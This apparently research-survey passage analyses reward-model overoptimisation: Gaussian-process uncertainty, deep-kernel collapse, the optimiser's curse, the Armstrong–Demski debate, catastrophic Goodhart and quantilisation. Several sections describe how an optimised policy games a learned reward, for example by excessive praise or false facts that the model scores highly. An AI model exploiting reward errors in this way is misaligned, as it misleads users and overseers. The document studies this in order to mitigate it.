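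If the penalty for uncertainty is z standard deviations, an input far from the data scores m − zs, where m is the prior mean and s is the prior standard deviation. The agent stays near the data only if some familiar option scores higher. When reward scores are centered on zero, the agent is more likely to move away from the data on hard prompts. If every rated response to a prompt is below average, a model with a prior mean of zero predicts a higher reward, before the penalty, for an unfamiliar response.

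Lowering the prior mean keeps even an agent that ignores variance close to the data. With m = −3, the predicted reward at x = 3 is −2.98. But because the model favors smooth functions, an extremely low prior mean can create a false peak between observations. Suppose x = 0 and x = 1 both have an observed reward of −1 and the prior mean is −100. The predicted reward has to rise by 99 to reach each observation, and the smoothest such curve keeps rising between them. At x = 0.5 the model predicts a reward of 8.8 with a standard deviation of only 0.17, so no reasonable variance penalty would remove the peak. With m = −3, the prediction there is a harmless −0.80.

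If the data are comparisons, lowering a constant prior mean lowers every predicted reward equally, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. A designer would have to use a prior mean that decreases with distance from trusted responses, or include comparisons with a response whose reward is known.

### Deep kernels

A neural network can learn features in which distance is more meaningful. Deep kernel learning applies an ordinary kernel to the output of a network g:

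k(g(x), g(x′))

The usual method trains the network's weights together with the length-scale and noise by maximising the marginal likelihood. This was supposed to prevent overfitting, but Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, found that it could overfit more than an ordinary neural network. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood for N ratings is minus the objective that Xiao and Yu minimise, with the mean function set to zero:

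−½ log|K + σₙ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

The first term, the complexity penalty, improves when the inputs are more strongly correlated. Ober and colleagues' argument runs as follows.

1. Write K + σₙ²I as s²A, where s² is an overall scale that training can adjust.
2. The likelihood is highest when s² = yᵀA⁻¹y/N.
3. Substituting this value makes the second term, which measures the fit, equal to −N/2, whatever the kernel.
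4. Any difference between trained kernels must therefore come from the complexity term, which training can improve by making all the inputs look alike.

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that the argument overlooks the scale, which enters the complexity term as s². Because s² depends on both the kernel and the ratings, the fit to the data still matters. If it didn't, they argue, ordinary GPs would always learn enormous length-scales, which doesn't happen in practice. Wilson and three of his co-authors introduced deep kernel learning.

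Their algebra is right, but a small example suggests why deep kernels may overfit anyway. Three inputs have noiseless ratings of −1, 0 and 1, and the network places them at equal distances along a line. If they lie in the order of their ratings, moving them closer together keeps raising the likelihood, even as all the correlations approach 1, whereas in the order −1, 1, 0 it eventually lowers the likelihood without limit. An ordinary kernel cannot reorder its inputs, so the ratings limit the length-scale, but a flexible network can arrange the training inputs in order of their ratings, and then the fit to the data no longer prevents collapse.

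This matters for pessimism because the variance depends on the distance between features. If the network gives a new response a correlation of 0.99 with a rated one, the standard deviation of its reward is at most 0.14 times its prior value, however unusual the response is. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes deep kernel GPs as "notoriously" prone to feature collapse and the overconfidence it causes.

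Ober and colleagues first fitted a deep kernel to 200 points on a line. The fit was jagged and extrapolated wildly, and the kernel gave nearly all pairs of points a correlation close to 1. A plain network of the same design overfitted less. The researchers then trained models to predict age from 23,708 photographs of faces, starting from a pretrained network. The table gives averages per photograph over three runs.

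| Network during GP training | Batch size | Training objective | Log likelihood of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 1.05 | −7.6 |
| Fixed | 200 | 0.75 | −5.4 |
| Trained further | 100 | 1.03 | −4.7 |
| Trained further | 200 | 1.43 | −10.4 |

The configuration with the highest training objective had the worst test result. Results for the fixed network varied a lot between runs, so it is unclear from the table which approach is better at the smaller batch size. Deep kernels still did far better than the plain networks, whose log likelihoods were around −50.

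Ober and colleagues credit the past successes of deep kernels to the noise from training on small random batches, rather than to the marginal likelihood. But the exact marginal likelihood does not split into a sum over judgements, so training in batches requires inducing points again. Existing last-layer reward models take the simpler approach of keeping a pretrained network fixed.

A more thorough remedy is to average over many plausible settings of the network's weights. On the 200 points, this eliminated the overfitting. On the faces, an approximate version, which samples the weights by adding noise during training, raised the log likelihood from −6.9 to 0.42 for a deep kernel trained from scratch. A plain network averaged the same way scored 0.39, so most of the improvement on that task came from the averaging, not the GP.

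Wilson and colleagues suggest maximising a conditional marginal likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts some of the data after seeing the rest. They report that this helps most when data are scarce. They also mention weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small.

Other researchers constrain the network directly. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the network can distort distances. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a two-sided version that also stops the network from mapping distant inputs to nearly the same features. This works if the distance between raw inputs is meaningful, but it often isn't for text. For example, adding "not" to an answer barely changes the text but can turn a good answer into a bad one.

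### Deep Gaussian processes

A deep Gaussian process replaces a neural network's layers with GPs, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, 2025) compared deep GPs with ensembles of neural networks and with deep sigma point processes, a variant of deep GPs that passes a few learned points through the layers instead of random samples. The task was to predict a property of 45,730 protein structures from nine features. Calibration error here is the average gap between the share of values that should fall within the model's intervals and the share that do.

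| Model | Calibration error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep GP | 0.132 | 3.43 |
| Ensemble | 0.112 | 5.53 |
| Deep sigma point process | 0.026 | 4.02 |

The deep GP made the most accurate predictions but was overconfident at almost every level. When van der Lende and colleagues corrupted the test inputs with noise, missing values and outliers, its calibration became worse than either alternative's, while the ensemble's stayed at about 0.11. They recommend ensembles as the robust choice in their abstract, but on this task the sigma point model was still the best calibrated at most levels of corruption. All the GP models used only 50 to 200 inducing points, so some of the overconfidence may come from that approximation.

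### How an optimiser exploits the variance estimate

Random corruption is a milder test than policy training because it does not search for inputs on which the model is wrong. A pessimistic agent looks for responses with high predicted reward and low variance, so it avoids errors where the variance is high but has no reason to avoid errors where the variance is low.

Suppose human ratings hardly depend on how much an answer praises the user, as long as the praise stays within the ordinary range. Training may then give the praise feature a length-scale of 10. The policy starts from an answer rated 1 and increases praise by 3 units. The model predicts a reward of 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the answer scores 0.66 after a penalty of one standard deviation. If rewards actually vary with a length-scale of 1 outside the ordinary range, the prediction should be 0.01 with a standard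 deviation of 1.00, which gives a score of −0.99. The kernel places the new answer close to the data because the old ratings contained no evidence that this much praise mattered.

In a more extreme case, the features leave out something important. Two answers that differ only in whether a cited fact is true may have almost identical features. The GP then gives the false answer nearly the same reward and variance as the true one, so a larger penalty on the variance will not separate them.

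Such coincidences can affect training even when they are too rare to appear in testing. Suppose one sampled response in 10,000 is a bad answer with the features of a top-rated one. A test set of 1,000 responses will probably contain none, but a training run of 1,000 steps with 512 responses each will contain about 51. Each high reward they receive makes similar responses more likely.

Collecting ratings of these responses may not correct the model either. If people rate the true answers 1 and the false ones −1, but both have the same features, the GP is fitted to conflicting ratings of a single input. Its predicted mean depends on how many of each kind people rated, and the conflict is modelled as noise. As more ratings arrive, the epistemic variance shrinks towards zero, and the noise looks like disagreement between raters even though they agree. Only features that distinguish the true answers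 from the false ones would remove the error.

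## Whether modelling uncertainty prevents overoptimisation

Suppose that, unlike in the example of the true and false answers, a Gaussian process has features that capture everything that matters, and its prior and noise variance match the world. An agent that maximises the posterior mean then won't get systematically less reward than it predicts, however hard it searches. The AI alignment researchers Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski disagree about how far this still holds when the model is only roughly right.

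### Selecting overestimated options

Picking the highest of several noisy scores favours options whose scores are too high, even if each score is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates it with options that are all worth 0 and whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best of three scores averages 0.85, and the best of 30 averages about 2. The best of 12,500, the largest number of responses Coste and colleagues sampled, averages about 3.9. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) groups best-of-n overoptimisation with the optimiser's curse because both come from taking the maximum of noisy scores.

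Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior and rank the options by their posterior means. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recounts that its author and colleagues published a similar correction a year later. Suppose the true rewards have a N(0, 1) distribution and each score adds an independent Gaussian error with variance σ². The posterior mean is then

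score / (1 + σ²)

If the true reward has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 4 gives a posterior mean of 0.6. A score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 gives a posterior mean of 1.6, so the option with the lower score is the better choice. A Gaussian process with the same prior makes this correction automatically. After a single rating y at x with noise variance σₙ², its posterior mean at x is y/(1 + σₙ²).

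Ranking options by posterior mean instead of raw score reverses the effect of noise on which options are selected. Across many options, raw scores have a standard deviation of 2.24 if the error variance is 4 and 1.12 if it is 0.25, so the highest raw scores come mostly from the noisy group. The posterior means have standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.89 respectively, so the highest posterior means come mostly from the precise group.

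*AISC team report* (2023), by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, explains why no disappointment remains on average. The agent's choice depends only on the data, so once the data are fixed, the chosen option is too, and its average true reward is by definition its posterior mean. This holds whether the agent picks the option with the highest posterior mean or picks one at random. The chosen option may still turn out badly, but nobody with the same information could have predicted that.

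If all the errors have the same variance, the correction multiplies every score by the same number. This lowers the forecast for the winner but doesn't change which option wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws this distinction for randomised experiments, where an experimenter who only needs to pick the best treatment doesn't also have to estimate its effect. The correction can therefore change which response an agent chooses only if errors or priors differ between options.

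### What a variance penalty is for

The posterior mean already discounts unreliable scores, so subtracting a variance penalty from it discounts them a second time. One reason to do so is risk aversion. Suppose the designer values a return G at −exp(−G/τ), so that losses hurt more than equal gains help. For a Gaussian return with mean μ and variance σ², the certain return that the designer would value equally is

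μ − σ²/(2τ)

This has the same form as the variance penalty that Hahami and colleagues derived from an adversary. In the earlier example, option A has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and option B has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. With τ = 2, the formula gives 0.998 for A and 1.25 for B, so the designer prefers B. With τ = 0.5, it gives 0.99 for A and 0.50 for B, so the designer prefers A.

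This reason doesn't apply if the reward function already measures how much the designer values each outcome. The average reward is then the right objective, and a penalty would count the same caution twice.

The other reason is that the model may be misspecified. A wrong prior can look harmless until the agent starts choosing the highest-scoring options. Suppose the true rewards and the errors both have variance 1, but the designer assumes that the rewards have variance 9. The model then forecasts each reward by multiplying its score by 0.9 instead of 0.5. For an option picked at random, the forecast is still correct on average. For the highest-scoring of 100 options, the forecast averages 3.19, while the true reward averages only 1.77. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that Bayesian estimates are arguably most sensitive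 to the prior when the same data are used to select an option and evaluate it.

A variance penalty protects against such mistakes only if the model's posterior variance is larger where the model is wrong. Suppose the model uses an error variance of 0.25 for the score of 3, although the true error variance is 4. It then predicts a reward of 2.4 with a posterior variance of 0.2, the same variance as for the score of 2. The penalty lowers both predictions equally, so the agent still makes the wrong choice. For the same reason, the penalty does not correct mistakes that every member of an ensemble shares.

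### A robot that is 50.1 per cent sure

Armstrong argues that ignoring an uncertain possibility is sometimes correct. In his example, a robot moves along a row of three squares. One candidate reward function gives it 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives it 1 for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns the first function a probability of 50.1 per cent and cannot learn more. An average-case agent maximises the mean reward, so it goes left and stays there forever, earning nothing if the second function is true.

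Armstrong points out that this apparent failure is a good policy even by the standard of the second function, if we judge it before we know which function is more probable. If both functions are equally likely to be the favourite, a robot that commits to the favourite gives each function half of all turns on average, while a robot that keeps moving between the two squares gives each less than half because it wastes turns crossing the middle.

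Armstrong concludes that people fear this behaviour because they know something about their preferences that the candidate functions leave out. One example is diminishing returns, since twice as much friendship does not make up for a total absence of fun. He changes both candidates so that, after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). The robot's best policy now returns to both squares infinitely often, no matter how the robot divides its probability between the two functions or discounts the future.

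The robot is still maximising an average, with no penalty for variance. It hedges because each extra turn on a square is worth less than the last. But if returns diminish too slowly, the robot can take a very long time to act on an improbable reward function. If we ignore the cost of crossing, a robot that gives the left square a probability of 90 per cent first leaves it after about 3,000 turns. At 99 per cent, it first leaves after about 4 × 10⁴² turns. If the value of a turn fell as 1/√n instead, the robot at 99 per cent would first leave after about 9,800 turns.

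The result also depends on the available options. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 under the first function and 0.5 under the second. Its average is 0.60, so the robot goes there and earns some reward under both. In another version, a square is worth 1.5 under the first function and −0.1 under the second. Its average is 0.70, so the robot chooses it and does active harm if the second function is the true one.

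Armstrong thinks that designers need not worry much about overoptimisation if the agent averages over candidate reward functions on a common scale, the candidates include any diminishing returns, and the true reward function is among them with a fair probability. He considers the last condition the hardest to meet, because learning methods tend to favour simple functions and human preferences are complicated.

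### Demski's objections

In a separate proposal, Armstrong considered a robot whose designers penalise it for running over a baby, so it takes a route over some vases instead. He suggested that the robot treat the baby as one example of things worth protecting, and estimate how likely any unfamiliar object is to be another. It could also correct for its designers' overconfidence. If they first estimate that one object in twelve is valuable, then raise this to one in nine and later one in six, but in hindsight still value one in three, the robot can learn to use one in three.

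In his reply, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the selection effect behind the optimiser's curse. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

His first argument is that an average of imperfect reward functions is itself an imperfect reward function. It may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees no reason it wouldn't fail eventually. This argument applies directly to the average-case rule.

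Demski then questions the proof that posterior means are free of predictable disappointment, because it averages over the agent's own prior. If that prior is wrong, the agent can repeatedly see its forecasts turn out too high and still not correct them, since Bayesian updating does not in general guarantee calibration. An estimate is calibrated if nobody can improve it by systematically raising or lowering it according to its size. He thinks calibration would largely deal with the optimiser's curse, but an agent becomes calibrated by seeing many outcomes, and strong optimisation leads to outcomes it has rarely or never seen.

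Many Bayesian guarantees also assume realisability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Otherwise, the agent's beliefs may never settle, even with unlimited evidence. Demski considers the assumption unrealistic because the agent is a small part of the world it is modelling. Gaussian processes weaken the assumption without removing it. With a squared-exponential kernel and enough data, the posterior mean can approximate any continuous function of the input features, but the true reward may depend on something the features omit.

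An agent that maximises average reward over several candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, can choose a bad outcome even when the true function is among them. Suppose every candidate scores outcomes between 0 and 1, and the true one has probability w. An outcome that scores 0 under the true function and 1 under all the others has an average of 1 − w, while an outcome that scores 1 under the true function and 0 under the others has an average of w. If w is below one half, the agent may therefore prefer the outcome that scores 0 under the true function. If w is above one half and some outcome scores 1 under the true function, the chosen outcome scores at least (2w − 1)/w under it, which is 0.33 for w = 0.6 and 0.89 for w = 0.9.

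Demski accepts that this worst case is too pessimistic, because plausible candidates tend to agree with the true function about many outcomes. For example, if no outcome that scores 0 under the true function scores more than 0.5 under any other candidate, the threshold for w falls from one half to one third. But he knows of no good reason to expect a particular amount of agreement about the extreme outcomes that a powerful optimiser finds.

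### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong agreed that the argument needs realisability, but said that his research secures it by definition. He defines the reward function that people ought to want as the output of a specified process for combining their preferences, so the correct function is in the agent's set of candidates if that set is large enough. He added that the agent doesn't have to foresee every problem, as long as its reward function scores each one as bad when it arises.

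He also argued that the one-half threshold holds only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. Suppose that 1 per cent of resources secures 99 per cent of the true reward, and that the other candidates value all resources equally. Reserving 1 per cent of resources for the true reward then gains 0.99w on average and loses 0.01(1 − w), so it is worthwhile whenever w exceeds 1 per cent.

This is a strong reply when the candidates compete for resources that the agent can divide. It does not help when they disagree about whether the same outcome is good or bad, because then there is nothing to divide. One example is Armstrong's square, which is worth either 1.5 or −0.1. Another is a reward model that rates flattery highly when the user is better off without it.

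Demski answered that extra information of this kind can reduce the problem, but that it was unclear whether such information could eliminate it. He preferred methods that do not assume realisability, partly because he doubted that people have an exact reward function. By the end, the two agreed that more assumptions about the candidates were needed, and disagreed mainly about whether a designer could expect to get those assumptions right.

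### When the prior is wrong

The AI Safety Camp team tested both sides of the dispute on toy examples. When the agent knew the distributions of rewards and errors, maximising the posterior mean was always the best policy, but this did not always mean choosing a high score. In one example, each error was Gaussian with its own randomly drawn standard deviation, which the agent could not see. The expected true reward rose with the score up to a point, then fell back towards the prior mean because higher scores were mainly due to large errors. In another example, the errors came from three sources with different averages, and the expected reward rose and fell several times as the score increased.

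A simpler version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the true rewards are distributed as N(0, 1). The error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for nine scores in ten and 3 for the tenth, and nobody can tell which kind of error a score has. The last column shows the prediction of a model that uses a single Gaussian error with the correct overall variance.

| Score | Chance that the error is of the large kind | Expected true reward | Prediction with one Gaussian error |
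|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16% | 1.58 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 59% | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.52 | 2.02 |
| 6 | Almost 100% | 0.60 | 3.03 |

An agent with the Gaussian model prefers a score of 6 to a score of 2, whereas an agent with the correct model prefers the 2. The Gaussian agent expects a reward of 3.03 from the 6 but gets 0.60 on average. A variance penalty would not change its choice because the model assigns the same variance to every score, a fault that Gaussian process regression with constant noise shares.

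The team's last example divided actions into safe ones, whose scores were reliable, and unsafe ones, whose scores were mostly noise. An agent that knew the true distribution could avoid the unsafe actions. When the agent had only an estimate of that distribution, unsafe actions with high scores misled it again. The team argues that this happens because an approximate posterior mean is itself a proxy, so maximising it selects for its errors. Adding a layer of uncertainty about the prior would introduce further errors. The team concludes that Bayesian reasoning prevents the optimiser's curse when the beliefs are right, but that the curse can return when they are misspecified.

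### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

Designers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from errors they have not modelled. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether the penalty can do this depends on how common extreme errors are. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. A Gaussian is light-tailed.

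If U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average U with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A policy that raises the probability of an error above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred increases the average error by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of 0.08. Raising the probability of an error above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand increases the average by the same amount, at a divergence of only 0.002. Exploiting more extreme errors therefore requires less divergence. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference the rest of the time, so its true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

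With a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, increasing the average error by 1.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 1.1, whatever the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as the designer relaxes the KL penalty.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare events more heavily. In the example with 1/t³, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 for the threshold of 100 and 9.2 for the threshold of 10,000, so the penalty now rises with the size of the error. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how far the learned reward can rise, for a class of tails that includes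 some heavier than exponential. However, this does not ensure that the true reward improves.

A Gaussian process assumes the favourable case, in which reward errors have light tails. Under its posterior, the probability that a reward is overestimated by more than ten standard deviations is about 10⁻²³. If real errors exceeded t with probability 1/t³, an error above 10 would occur once in a thousand responses. A percentile guarantee or KL weight derived from the Gaussian posterior would then be far too lenient.

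Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores were approximately Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light tails in a learned reward also suggest, but do not prove, that its errors are light-tailed.

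### Errors that depend on the true reward

If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain overoptimisation. Suppose the true reward V and the error X are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1. At a KL divergence of K from the reference, the policy with the highest proxy reward has a true reward √K above the reference's, so true reward keeps rising with K. Aouad and colleagues recount that Gao and colleagues (2023) found, in experiments on language models, that the gold reward rises roughly as √K and then declines. Independent Gaussian errors explain the rise but not the decline.

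Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors depend on the true reward. A policy optimised towards high errors may, for instance, write responses with features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. They show that their favourable result can fail even when this dependence is slight. In their example, the true reward V has a N(0, 1) distribution, and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The learned reward is unbiased for every value of V, and no error is heavy-tailed.

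Selecting responses with high scores still selects mediocre ones, because large errors are more common than exceptional responses. The average true reward is 0.57 among responses that score above 2 and 0.34 among those that score above 3. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It approaches 1 instead, because the mediocre responses closest to 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. Their argument still holds, because the true reward stays bounded however high the score.

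A posterior mean that accounted for how the error depends on the true reward would avoid this overoptimisation. But the designer would have to know that mediocre responses have the largest errors, and a standard Gaussian process cannot represent that. Its noise variance is either constant or a function of the input, and the designer cannot make it depend on a true reward that nobody observes.

### Limiting the search

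Demski's essay ends by suggesting that an agent should limit how hard it optimises, and that the limit should loosen as the agent becomes more certain of the reward. One way to limit optimisation is Jessica Taylor's quantilisation. A quantiliser ranks the options that a base policy, such as an imitation of human behaviour, would produce, and picks at random from the top fraction q rather than choosing the option with the highest score.

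A quantiliser makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the average of any nonnegative measure of harm rises by at most the same factor. If one in 10,000 of the base policy's answers is disastrous, then at most one in 100 is disastrous for a quantiliser with q = 0.01, even if nobody knows which answers are the disastrous ones.

Jeremy Gillen, who calls this general approach soft optimisation, proposes setting q from the measured reliability of the reward model. The agent has a probability distribution over reward functions, which he notes could be a Gaussian process. Held-out data show how well this distribution predicts the true rewards of the base policy's options. The 1/q rule then limits how much worse the predictions can be for the options the agent selects. The agent selects options in the way that gives the best worst-case return over the reward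 functions that satisfy this limit.

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let σ be the root-mean-square error of the predicted rewards under the base policy. After selection, the mean squared error is at most σ²/q, so the true reward is on average at most σ/√q below the prediction. If the predictions are distributed as N(0, 1) under the base policy, the best values of q are approximately as follows.

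| Error σ | Best q | Average predicted reward | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 1.76 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 2.42 | 1.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 2.84 | 2.19 |

Reducing q further would raise the predicted reward but lower the guarantee. For σ = 0.1, the guarantee falls from 1.71 at q = 2 per cent to 0.20 at q = 0.1 per cent. Unlike a variance penalty, this bound holds even if the errors depend on the true reward or are far from Gaussian. But it requires a good estimate of σ, and a held-out sample can miss a very large, very rare error.

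The agent can also do no better than the best options the base policy is likely to produce. Gillen expects this loss of capability to tempt people to bypass the limit. He also warns that a quantiliser might build a successor that maximises without restraint.

Karwowski and colleagues limit optimisation by stopping it early. Their method assumes the designer can put an upper bound θ on the angle between the learned reward vector and the true one, after removing the parts of each that do not affect the ranking of policies. During training, the occupancy vector moves through the polytope of possible policies, and at first it can move straight in the direction of the learned reward. When it reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow the face, so the learned reward rises more slowly per unit of distance.

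Suppose the path now makes an angle a with the learned reward. The angle between the path and the true reward could be up to θ larger, so the true reward could be falling if a + θ exceeds 90 degrees. Training should therefore stop once the learned reward's rate of increase drops below sin θ times the maximum rate. For θ = 30 degrees, this means stopping when the rate has fallen to half its maximum, and for θ = 10 degrees, when it has fallen to 17 per cent.

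When Karwowski and colleagues repeated their experiments on small artificial MDPs with this rule, the true reward never fell during training. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. A reader of an online summary of the work objected that randomly drawn reward functions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, which makes a fall in true reward more likely than with realistic errors. The experiments partly allow for this, because the researchers blended each pair of reward functions in different proportions to produce a range of angles.

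A designer could estimate θ by drawing reward functions from a Gaussian process posterior and measuring their angles to the mean, but the estimate would be only as good as the kernel. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward where those are available. If θ is too large, training stops sooner than it needs to. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer applies, and the true reward can fall as far as it would have without early stopping.
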